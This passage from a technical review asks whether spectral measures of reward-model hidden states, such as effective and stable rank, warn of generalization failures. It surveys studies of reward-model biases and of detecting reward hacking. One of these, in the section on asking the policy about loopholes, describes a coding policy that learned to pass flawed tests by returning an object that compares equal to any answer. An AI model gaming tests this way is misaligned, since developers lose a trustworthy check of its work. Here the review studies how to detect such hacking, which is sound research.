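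To correct this, Xie and colleagues divided each pair's loss by the distance between its hidden states, relative to a running average. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose from 75.41% to 80.71%, and the overall average rose to 73.57%. On RM-Bench, this raised accuracy on hard pairs from 29.5% to 32.5% and lowered it on easy pairs from 84.6% to 83.8%. Hong and colleagues' penalty produced the same trade-off, but a larger one. Training that favors widely separated pairs might concentrate the hidden states in the directions that separate them, which would lower the effective rank. Xie and colleagues did not test this.

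### Keeping the ability to generate text

An earlier method gave larger gains on unfamiliar data, and it may also preserve the rank of the hidden states. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, were concerned that a new, randomly initialized reward head distorts what the language model learned in pretraining. They kept the layer that predicts the next token and trained it alongside the reward head, on the same hidden states. The combined loss was

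(1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text loss

where α balances the two. The simplest text loss, which they made their default, rewards the model for giving the preferred response a high probability.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that reward models based on Gemma-2B ranked correctly. The prompts and responses in HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are of different kinds from those in the training data. In the "frozen" versions, only a small network on top of the language model was trained.

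| Training pairs | Method | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |

With 400,000 pairs, the text loss added 1.1 points on familiar data, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. It also reduced overoptimization. In best-of-n sampling with 7-billion-parameter reward models, the responses chosen by the model with the text loss averaged a gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model. When Yang and colleagues trained policies with PPO, gold scores began to fall early under the ordinary reward models but kept rising under those with the text loss.

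Predicting the next token from tens of thousands of possibilities requires hidden states that vary in many directions, so the text loss should keep them from shrinking toward a line. A higher effective rank could therefore partly explain the improvement. But Yang and colleagues' main results include no measurements of rank, and the text loss has other effects, such as giving the model extra training on good responses.

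The frozen models show that keeping the original effective rank is not enough for a reward model to generalize well. Their hidden states come from an unchanged language model, so preference training can't have lowered their effective rank, but they still had the lowest accuracy in every column, on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

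## Can a reward model fail without collapsing, or collapse without failing?

A reward model with a normal effective rank can still fail, because its score depends on one direction and a bias can lie along it. A reward model can also lose most of its effective rank without making more errors, because most directions don't affect the score. A developer who relied on effective rank would therefore miss some bad reward models and reject some good ones. The evidence is mostly indirect, because the studies looked for the causes of errors and didn't look for a link with rank.

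### One language model, two ways to compute a reward

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model trained from the same base model, on the same pairs and with the same loss. An explicit reward model uses a reward head, while an implicit one uses DPO's reward, which depends on the probability of every token in the response. The table gives the percentage of pairs each kind ordered correctly, averaged over six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

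| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Math from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

To explain the gap, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a pair changes the reward of a response the model has never seen. They assumed that the hidden states stay fixed. If the new response has hidden state h, an explicit model's reward for it changes by

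η σ(−Δ) h·(h₊ − h₋)

where η is the learning rate. A paraphrase of the preferred response usually has a hidden state close to h₊, so its reward rises too.

For an implicit model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in the training responses. Each term is a dot product of hidden states multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the two tokens. For the preferred response, the coefficient is positive when the tokens match but can be negative when they differ, especially if either could plausibly have replaced the other. This is because token probabilities must sum to one, so making "yes" more likely as the first word of an answer can make "certainly" less likely, although both express agreement.

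Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree, then tested them on paraphrases of all eight. The explicit models ordered every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit models had been perfect on the original wording but ordered only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly, far worse than guessing.

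They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. On a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point of a network once, implicit models recognized correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than explicit ones, though they could not produce any themselves.

For single-token responses and fixed hidden states, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on unseen tokens regardless of the hidden states, while an explicit model can reach 100% if the hidden states are well organized. Both models produce the same hidden states for the same text, so every spectral measure is equal for the two. In the experiments, training also changed the hidden states, so the models' effective ranks may have differed. Even so, a single number computed for each model before use could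 not have predicted both results, because the explicit models did better on paraphrases and the implicit ones did better when chat-trained models judged math and code.

### A bias along one direction

Reward models with an ordinary reward head can have a similar problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) searched for the directions behind several biases in five public reward models. To find the direction for uncertainty, they wrote two versions of each answer, one stated flatly and one that began with an admission of doubt. They averaged the last-layer hidden states of each version, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. They then removed this direction, p, from every hidden state before passing it to the reward head.

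One of the five, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. On grade-school math questions, it scored a hedged correct answer above a flatly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Removing one direction out of 4,096 raised this to 68.1% and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 89.4% to 89.3%.

Effective rank could not have revealed this bias, because removing p from the hidden states gives the same rewards as removing it from the reward head:

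w·(h − (p·h)p) = (w − (w·p)p)·h

A developer could therefore correct the bias without changing the hidden states, and the biased and corrected models would have identical spectra. *HARVE* (2026) takes this approach. It finds pairs in which a reward model scores a response that games it higher than a good response, averages the shift in hidden state from the good response to the gaming one, and edits the reward head to be less sensitive to that shift.

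Not every bias is this simple. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect each bias from the hidden states, removed the direction it used, and then trained another. The table shows the range of AUC across the five reward models. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Bias | AUC before removal | AUC after removal |
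|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Position of the answer in a list | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Style of particular language models | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

They conclude that length, position and uncertainty each lie mostly along one direction, and that sycophancy and style do not. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker for style than for sycophancy, because removing one direction reduced the style classifier's accuracy to near chance in four of the five models.

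For sycophancy, removing a direction often did more harm than good. On one set of reasoning questions, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI accepted a user's wrong suggestion 55.4% of the time before the removal and 52.4% after. But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 78.0% to 19.6%.

### The same spectrum with different accuracy

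Preference training can strengthen a shortcut with little effect on effective rank. Suppose the hidden states vary in 100 independent directions, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One coordinate is the true quality of a response and another is its length. The reward head gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and ignores the rest. If the reward has correlation ρ with quality, the share of random pairs in the right order is

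1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

At first ρ is 0.8 and the share is 80%. Training then triples the spread of either the quality coordinate or the length coordinate.

| Hidden states | Effective rank, singular values | Participation ratio | Stable rank | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| Quality tripled | 98.8 | 65 | 12 | 92% |
| Length tripled | 98.8 | 65 | 12 | 63% |

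Effective rank barely falls whether the reward model improved or got worse. Participation ratio and stable rank fall a lot, but by the same amount in both cases. If length and quality were correlated in the training pairs, the training loss would not distinguish the two cases either.

### Memorizing who wrote the response

Some shortcuts may even raise effective rank. The reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained had learned which of 21 language models people tend to prefer. Telling the 21 models apart can take up to 20 directions, and memorizing the exceptions to those preferences may take more. The study did not compare memorization with rank, so this is a deduction, but it means a high effective rank is not reassuring by itself.

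In Verhoeven and colleagues' second dataset, one language model wrote all the candidate responses to each prompt, so the reward models could not use the writer's identity to predict preferences. Instead, they memorized traces of how the dataset's creators had recruited participants. Accuracy on unseen pairs suffered most for people with no more than a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. The training data did not include education level, so the reward models must have learned the pattern from the prompts and preferences.

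The reward models also generalized easily to pairs in which people preferred compliance with the request, but had to memorize pairs in which people preferred a refusal. In the dataset with 21 writers, the pairs that the models got right only after training on them often had a very short preferred response, sometimes a single word.

These associations don't prove what the reward models compute internally. Each pair was absent from only five of the 25 training runs, so the estimates for unseen pairs are noisy. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger base model led to the same conclusions.

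### Compression that removes both good and bad features

A fall in rank can be harmless if the lost directions were not useful. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) gives an example from a preference-tuned language model, though not a reward model. It copied activations from the tuned model into the base model and measured how far the base model's response probabilities moved toward the tuned model's. Copying only the top four components, which held about 15% of the variance, had nearly the full effect. The other 85% would count toward effective rank but was hardly needed to shift the probabilities.

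Some developers deliberately compress a reward model's representations. An information bottleneck converts the hidden state into a noisy code and adds a penalty, with weight β, on how much information the code keeps about the text. *InfoRM* (2024) proposed this to filter out features irrelevant to human preferences.

In *Compression at a Cost* (2026), Liu and Shukla examined which features survive the bottleneck in reward models trained on safety preferences. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, on the activations just before and just after the bottleneck. The bottleneck eliminated the spurious features but also weakened the features relevant to safety. On RewardBench, ordinary reward models scored higher on average than the compressed model with the best β.

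Compression therefore both helped and harmed the same reward models. A developer who saw only that effective rank had fallen could not tell how much of the lost variation was spurious and how much was useful.

### When people disagree

A richer representation also has a limit that comes from the preference labels. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider reward models that first convert each response to an embedding, such as a hidden state, and then compute the reward from it. Let p be the share of people who prefer one response to another, and let p_φ be the average of p over all pairs that the embedding φ cannot tell apart from this one. They prove that the loss above the best possible level is exactly

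E[KL(p ‖ p_φ)] + E[KL(p_φ ‖ σ(Δ))]

where KL measures how far the second probability is from the first. The first term, the embedding loss, comes from treating different responses as the same. The second, the agreement cost, comes from preferences that no single score can match.

In one example, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the embedding gives A and C the same vector, they get the same reward, and the model predicts an even split between them. If the embedding separates all three, the model still can't match the preferences. A's reward would have to exceed B's by log 2, B's would have to exceed C's by log 2, and C's would have to exceed A's by log 2, but these three differences must sum to zero.

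Dong, Yu and Poupart prove that as an embedding makes finer distinctions, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls or stays the same, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises or stays the same. They conclude that an intermediate number of dimensions may be best. On simulated preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

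However, the theorem doesn't show that a richer embedding makes the best achievable reward model worse. In the example, the best choice under either embedding is to give all three responses the same reward, which leaves an excess loss of 0.057 nats per pair. The finer embedding only moves this loss from the first term to the second. An embedding that keeps every distinction of a coarser one can reproduce the coarser model's rewards, so its lowest achievable loss cannot be higher. Where the embeddings were nested in this way, the minimum at an intermediate dimension probably came from imperfect fitting of the rewards.

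The theorem also concerns which responses an embedding separates, not how many directions it spreads them over. For example, a thousand responses embedded at different points on a line have no embedding loss, but their effective rank is 1, which would trigger a warning of collapse.

### Measures that include the reward head

The natural remedy is to weight each direction by its effect on the reward. If the centered hidden states have principal directions vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, the variance of the reward is

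Var(r) = Σ λᵢ(w·vᵢ)²

and direction i contributes the share λᵢ(w·vᵢ)²/Var(r). In the earlier example, the tripled quality coordinate supplies 94% of the reward's variance, and the tripled length coordinate supplies 84%. The shares therefore show which direction dominates the reward, but a developer still has to find out whether it represents quality or length.

Pooling responses to different prompts can give misleading results. Fein and colleagues tested an existing length correction. When they pooled responses to many prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average was 0.116 with the correction, slightly worse than the 0.10 without it. Removing the length direction reduced the same-prompt average to 0.04. Best-of-n sampling compares responses to the same prompt, so a developer should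 compute the shares from differences between such responses.

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used these differences to find new reward heads. They subtracted the rejected response's hidden state from the preferred one's in 550,000 pairs, found the principal directions of the differences, and tried each of the top 100 as a reward head. The table compares the best direction for each test with a head trained in the usual way, using hidden states from a fixed 2-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma.

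| Test | Trained head | Best direction | Its place by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 73.3% | 73.5% | 1st |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 46.7% | 66.0% | 4th |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 75.9% | 82.1% | 33rd |
| Humor and entertainment | 69.0% | 96.4% | 10th |

Choosing the best of 100 directions on the test itself exaggerates these gains. But the humor test has more than 80 pairs, so the best of 100 random directions would probably reach only about 65% by chance. The hidden states evidently contained information about humor that the trained head used poorly. That information would still improve the reward model's effective rank.

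Luo, Yang and colleagues explain the success of the top direction by arguing that a trained head should roughly align with a principal direction of the differences. Their derivation has a sign problem. For small reward gaps, σ(−Δ) is approximately 1/2 − Δ/4, and the minus sign leaves w = 0 as the only solution once the differences are centered. If m is the average difference before centering, Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the uncentered differences z, and λ is the weight of their penalty on ‖w‖², the same approximation gives

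w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹m

where I is the identity matrix. The head then depends on the average difference, and directions with more variance count for less. A likelier explanation for the result is that the reward model had already been through preference training, which stretches the differences along its original head. That would make the top direction close to the original head.

Two other measures also have weaknesses. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) found that the distance between two hidden states correlated with the gap between their rewards in every reward model it tested. Some correlation is inevitable because the distance limits how large the gap can be. Even a reward model that scores responses by length could show a strong correlation. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) measures the angle between the reward head and the hidden states of preferred and rejected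 responses. Shifting all the hidden states equally changes these angles but not the ranking, so the difference between the two groups is more informative than either group's angle.

None of these measures can identify a shortcut without examples of it. Pairs of responses that differ in only one feature, such as Fein and colleagues' hedged and flatly stated answers, provide them without human preference labels. If m_p is the average difference in hidden state between the two versions, then w·m_p is the feature's average effect on reward. Dividing this by the typical reward gap between responses to the same prompt shows whether the effect is large enough to change many rankings. This method works only for biases the developer thinks to test, and a pattern like the second round of recruitment would be hard to anticipate.

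## Which internal signals have tracked poor responses and reward hacking?

Several internal signals have tracked poor responses or reward hacking, but no study has shown that any of them identifies a bad reward model before a developer trains a policy on it. Stable rank, the only fully spectral signal, is used to score individual responses, not reward models. Questioning the policy about loopholes while it trains gives the clearest forecast of hacking.

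| Signal | Spectral? | What it needs | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers in a compressed reward model | Partly | A reward model with a bottleneck, and responses from before and after policy training | During policy training |
| Stable rank of one response's tokens | Yes | A language model and the response | Before or during |
| Similarity of the policy's hidden states | No | Preference labels or reward scores | Before or during, but untested as a warning |
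| The policy's answers about loopholes | No | Known examples of hacks, and AI judges | During policy training |

### Outliers in a compressed space

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for responses that differ sharply from those the policy generated before reinforcement learning. They compare them inside a reward model with an information bottleneck, the noisy compressed code that *InfoRM* introduced. Here the code s has 128 or 256 coordinates, and a small network computes the reward from it. Training penalizes information in the code using the KL divergence between the code's distribution and a standard normal. A coordinate therefore stays informative only if it lowers the preference loss by more than it raises the penalty.

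The next step is to compute the average code μ and the covariance Σ for responses from the starting policy. The Mahalanobis distance of a new response from this group is

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

If Σ has eigenvalues λᵢ and principal directions vᵢ, the same distance is

D² = Σᵢ (vᵢ·(s − μ))² / λᵢ

Dividing by λᵢ gives more weight to movement in directions where the starting responses hardly vary. If their variance is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, a response 5 units from the average has a distance of 0.5 if it moved along the first direction and 5 if it moved along the second.

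If the codes follow a normal distribution with k coordinates, the squared distance D² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. Miao and colleagues flag a response when the chance of a distance at least that large is below 0.01. With 128 coordinates, a typical distance is 11.3 and the threshold is about 13.0. They use the share of flagged responses to measure how severe the hacking is.

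This measure uses the spectrum but can't detect whether it has collapsed. It divides each direction by its own variance, so the average D² of the starting responses always equals k, whether the variance is spread evenly or lies almost entirely along one direction. The measure therefore provides no information about a reward model until the responses change. A developer could try it before policy training by comparing best-of-n selections with ordinary responses, but Miao and colleagues did not test this.

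### How well the outliers matched hacking

Miao and colleagues trained policies from four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and examined their responses to prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labeled a response as hacked if it repeated itself severely, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. In all four models and 15 datasets, the hacked responses were much further from the starting group than the other responses. Miao and colleagues plotted these distances but did not report rates of missed hacks or false alarms.

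These are conspicuous failures. A fluent, persuasive wrong answer would not meet GPT-4's criteria, so the results don't show that such answers become outliers.

When policies trained against ordinary reward models, the share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and rose sharply later. Miao and colleagues tracked this share on all 15 datasets only for Llama2-7B. The 1% threshold is also approximate, because they discarded outliers among the starting responses before computing Σ. That shrinks the estimated variances and probably raises the false-alarm rate, so a rise in the share during training is more informative than its level.

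The best evidence that the measure is useful is a test of early stopping on two datasets. Stopping Llama2-7B's training according to the flagged share produced a policy that GPT-4 rated above those from training longer or training with a KL penalty.

### Why it needs a special reward model

The 2024 paper computed a different outlier index by grouping the policy's responses into clusters, multiplying each cluster's size by the straight-line distance from its center to the nearest starting response, and adding up the results. In one run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. *InfoRM* reports that the index detects hacking with some delay and doesn't work in the hidden states of reward models without a bottleneck.

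The later study also found that outliers in ordinary reward models did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the many features in ordinary hidden states that are irrelevant to preferences. Their evidence is a pair of two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, so it may still be worth testing the Mahalanobis distance directly on ordinary hidden states. The test would need at least 4,097 responses, because a covariance matrix of 4,096 coordinates estimated from fewer has no inverse.

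The choice of distance matters. On one dataset, straight-line distances for hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily even in the compressed space, and only the Mahalanobis distance separated them clearly.

A developer with an ordinary reward model can use the method by training a second, compressed one and running the policy's responses through it. In the early-stopping test, the policy was trained against an ordinary reward model, and the warning signal came from the compressed one. Compression raised accuracy on RewardBench by 1.2 to 3.8 points in these experiments, but Liu and Shukla found that it lowered accuracy.

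### A reason to divide by the variance

There is a theoretical argument for using the inverse covariance. If the training responses hardly vary along some direction, the data leave the reward head's weight in that direction poorly determined. Suppose the true head w* could be any vector that satisfies (w* − w)ᵀΣ(w* − w) ≤ B, where w is the trained head. The lowest reward that a response with features h could then deserve is

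w·h − √B √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

The second term is a Mahalanobis distance from the origin. Miao and colleagues instead measure the distance from the average starting response, and they reduce the reward by a multiple of this distance during policy training.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the difference between two responses, so the relevant covariance is that of the differences. Miao and colleagues equate it with twice the covariance of single responses by assuming that the two responses in a pair are independent. This step is weak because both responses answer the same prompt. If a direction varies between prompts but not between answers to the same prompt, the single-response covariance would make it look well covered by the data, even though the training pairs barely constrain the head along it. The argument also assumes a linear head, while their reward model computes the reward with a small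 nonlinear network.

The penalty still helped. On prompts that test harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the Llama2-7B policy trained with the penalty in 39.2% of comparisons and the one trained on the same reward model without it in 16.3%. On prompts that test helpfulness, the margin was narrower, at 28.2% to 24.2%. But once a policy is trained to keep this distance small, a low flagged share is no longer independent evidence that the policy isn't hacking, so the developer needs another check, such as the GPT-4 comparisons.

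### Stable rank as a judge of responses

Tang and Yang compute the stable rank of the hidden states of each response's tokens and predict that people will prefer the response with the higher value. The method needs no preference labels or training. Its accuracy on RewardBench depends heavily on which language model supplies the hidden states. The table compares this accuracy with that of the best of three methods that prompt the same model to judge the responses.

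| Language model | Stable rank, all pairs | Best prompted judgment, all pairs | Stable rank, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.96% | 65.57% | 56.44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.36% | 58.14% | 43.90% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 70.87% | 66.27% | 61.82% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 75.95% | 65.85% | 66.54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.04% | 83.70% | 76.20% |

Model size doesn't explain the differences, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better than an 8-billion-parameter one. With Llama's hidden states, stable rank did worse than guessing on safety pairs. Accuracy also depended on the layer. It was about 50% in early and middle layers and rose only near the end of the network. A developer would need labeled pairs to find out whether the signal works in a particular model, which removes part of its advantage.

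### Is it measuring length?

Stable rank tends to favor shorter answers. Across 5,970 responses, it had a rank correlation of −0.29 with the number of tokens and −0.37 with the number of sentences. Tang and Yang see this as a virtue because many reward models favor long answers, but it could also inflate its accuracy wherever the worse response is usually longer.

The math pairs suggest this concern is real. Effective rank, which tends to rise with the number of tokens, picked the preferred math response only 12.75% of the time. Reversing its choices would give about 87%, slightly better than stable rank's 84.34%. The simplest explanation is that the wrong math answers were usually longer. If so, picking the shorter answer might work just as well without using hidden states. Tang and Yang do not report such a baseline.

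But length can't be the whole explanation. The preferred response usually had the higher effective rank on ordinary chat pairs and the lower one on math pairs. Stable rank did well on both, choosing correctly on 87% of the chat pairs.

Tang and Yang also argue that stable rank doesn't simply reward length, because cutting texts to 512 tokens barely changed its accuracy. This is a weak test, since three-quarters of the texts were already shorter than that. Comparing responses of equal length would be more informative.

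Best-of-n sampling on tasks with checkable answers gives some evidence that stable rank tracks answer quality. Four small language models each wrote 16 answers per question on five science and math benchmarks. Choosing the answer with the highest stable rank beat a random choice by 3 to 7 percentage points on average. The abstract gives the average gain over the models' usual single answer as 11.3 percentage points, but in the paper's detailed results no model gained more than about 6 points with 16 answers. The larger numbers are relative increases, such as 17% for a rise from 35.0% to 41.0%.

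### When stable rank becomes the target

Tang and Yang then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter policies to write responses with high stable rank. They computed stable rank in a frozen copy of the starting model, so a policy could not raise its reward by changing its own activations.

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average math accuracy rose from 28.0% to 32.4%, whereas it was 27.3% after training against a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. More than half of the gain came from a 30-problem competition on which the policy solved four problems instead of one. The second policy, which already specialized in reasoning, improved from 58.5% to 64.7%, while training against the reward model brought it to 62.7%. Both policies also improved in open-ended chat, according to an AI judge.

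These runs don't show that stable rank resists overoptimization. Freezing the model that computes the reward keeps training from changing how text is scored, but the policy can still learn to produce text that scores well without being good. Policies do this with reward models, which are usually frozen during policy training too. Training lasted only 300 to 400 steps with a KL penalty, and Tang and Yang don't show how quality changes as stable rank is optimized further. Gao and colleagues ran that kind of experiment for reward models.

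Repetition lowers stable rank because it makes the token states point in similar directions. One response that got stuck repeating the word "Image" had a low stable rank. A string of unrelated words might exploit the measure by raising stable rank and score well despite being useless, but this is only a guess based on the formula.

### Similar hidden states, similar rewards

The policy's hidden states also contain information about preferences. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that two responses with the same label, both preferred or both rejected, had more similar hidden states than two with different labels. The gap widened in deeper layers. Pairs with more similar hidden states also had smaller differences in reward. These patterns could partly reflect style, if preferred responses tend to share a length or format.

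The paper uses this information to improve a reward model during policy training. A small added module combines the policy's last-layer hidden states with the reward model's own, and only this module and the reward head keep training. The new training pairs need no human labels because they are the responses the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt.

Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% after training with a Qwen policy and to 78.6% with a Llama policy. The Llama policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the reward head, without the policy's hidden states, gave 31.0%, so part of the gain came from continuing to train the reward model. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, which is good evidence that the hidden states help.

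The paper does not test whether similarities between hidden states change before a policy begins to exploit its reward model, so these results do not establish that the similarities can serve as a warning.

### Asking the policy about loopholes

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, by Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), provides the most direct forecast of hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems, with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. The tests had three deliberate loopholes, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to any correct answer. They used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to check whether solutions really worked.

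At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of solutions that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. They asked the model whether each solution was correct, whether it would pass the flawed tests, and how it exploited them. Two AI judges graded the answers from 0 to 5. The warning score is the share of solutions for which all three grades were at least 4.

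The score passed 0.35 at about step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as a hacking rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began about 40 steps later. The score also gave information about later hacking that the current hacking rate did not. The table shows the average hacking rate 20 steps later for 200 checkpoints taken before sustained hacking began.

| Current hacking rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
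|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model that rarely hacked but had a high score was therefore more likely to hack soon than one that already hacked fairly often but had a low score. But the comparison doesn't control for training step. High-scoring checkpoints may have come later in training, in which case the step number would provide some of the same warning.

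The score seems to measure a model's ability to hack more than whether it is about to hack. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the complete tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its score stayed at about 0.73. A developer watching only the score would have expected more hacking than occurred. When they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original training.

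### The same signal in the activations

The questions rely on what the model writes, so Beigi and colleagues also looked for the signal in its activations. For each of the three questions, they computed a direction as the difference between the average activations just before high-graded and low-graded answers, as Fein and colleagues did for biases. Projections onto these directions distinguished new high-graded examples from the others with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. The projections also rose slightly before the grades did, by four to seven steps.

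Removing all three directions from the activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, and coding accuracy when no evaluator was involved fell only from 61% to 59%. But the removal also increased ordinary failures on the training tests.

These directions are not spectral measures, and fitting them takes labeled examples, which limits how early they can provide a warning. Beigi and colleagues fitted them at step 200, after hacking had become common, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. A developer partway through a first run would not have them yet. The directions still worked on types of exploit left out of the fitting, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.86, so directions from one run might provide an early warning in the next.

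## How should a proposed early warning be tested?

A fair test would compute the spectral measures for dozens of reward models before use, then record how well each model ranks unfamiliar responses and how well a policy trained with it performs. The comparison of two reward models described earlier falls far short of this. The test should also compare each spectral measure with the simple alternative of labeling a few hundred pairs from the new distribution.

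The result counts as a prediction only if the researchers choose the formula, layer, responses and expected direction before they see any outcomes. Otherwise, they can try many versions and report the one that happened to work.

### Changing one setting at a time

Studies of image classifiers offer a good method. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 networks and tested 40 measures against the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new images and its error on its training images. They varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer.

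A single correlation across all the networks can be misleading. In these experiments, a measure that detected only a network's depth and otherwise guessed would have an overall Kendall's tau of 0.362, because depth affects the generalization gap. Jiang and colleagues also computed tau within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting. They averaged it over the groups for each setting, then over the seven settings. By this stricter method, the depth-only measure scores only 0.11.

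One result is a reason for particular caution about spectral measures. A well-known theoretical bound multiplies the largest singular values of a network's layers, and a lower product should mean better generalization. In the experiments, a lower product was strongly associated with worse generalization.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that even these averages hide failures. The paper compares how often 24 measures correctly predicted which way the gap would move, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Each measure was wrong 100% of the time for at least one kind of change. Most reliably predicted the effect of changing the amount of training data, but all were poor at predicting the effects of changing width and depth.

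Effective rank could similarly predict generalization when reward models differ in their data but fail when they differ in size. A developer choosing between two reward models needs to know which case applies, so researchers should report how well the measure predicts in its worst setting as well as on average. Both studies tested models on new images from the same distribution as the training images, so their methods are more relevant to reward models than their rankings of the measures are.

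### A correlation that came from one run

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, show how easily an early warning can fail to replicate. They studied world models in a simulated moon lander environment. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next so that a planner can choose actions. In some training runs, the planner's score rose and then collapsed while the world model's validation loss kept improving.

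Smolyanskiy and Shock proposed using the share of the reward gradient that lies in directions the next 25 observations can reveal as a warning. The first version of their paper reported that this share had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the planner's score across one run's checkpoints, and that it could select good checkpoints. In further runs the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79, and they withdrew the claim. The same random seed led to collapse on one model of graphics card but not on another.

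They then screened 108 candidates, four summaries of each of 27 measures, on 17 runs. With that many candidates, some will correlate strongly by luck. A permutation test corrects for this by shuffling the outcomes among the runs many times and recording the largest correlation each time. None of the 108 passed. The best had a correlation of 0.82, but on 12 new runs it fell to −0.17 for one outcome and −0.09 for another.

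Smolyanskiy and Shock also set an alarm threshold on 19 runs and applied it unchanged to 13 later ones. It correctly flagged two collapses, missed seven and raised one false alarm.

The choice of coordinates mattered too. On a second task, the correlation was positive in all eight runs, but rescaling the internal states to have equal variance in every direction made it negative in all eight. Centering and the choice between singular values and eigenvalues could have similar effects on effective rank, which is a good reason to fix them in advance.

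Smolyanskiy and Shock suggest that measures computed on logged data may be unable to detect a failure that happens only in states the planner reaches. A reward model's spectrum has the same limitation when it is computed on a sample that contains none of the text a policy will later write.

### How well does accuracy predict policy quality?

A spectral warning has to predict generalization failures better than accuracy on labeled pairs does. Accuracy is strongly linked to best-of-n results in the largest study, but its link to reinforcement learning results is less certain.

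Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them new, where a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. They also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from the same language model, and trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models.

Other studies are much smaller:

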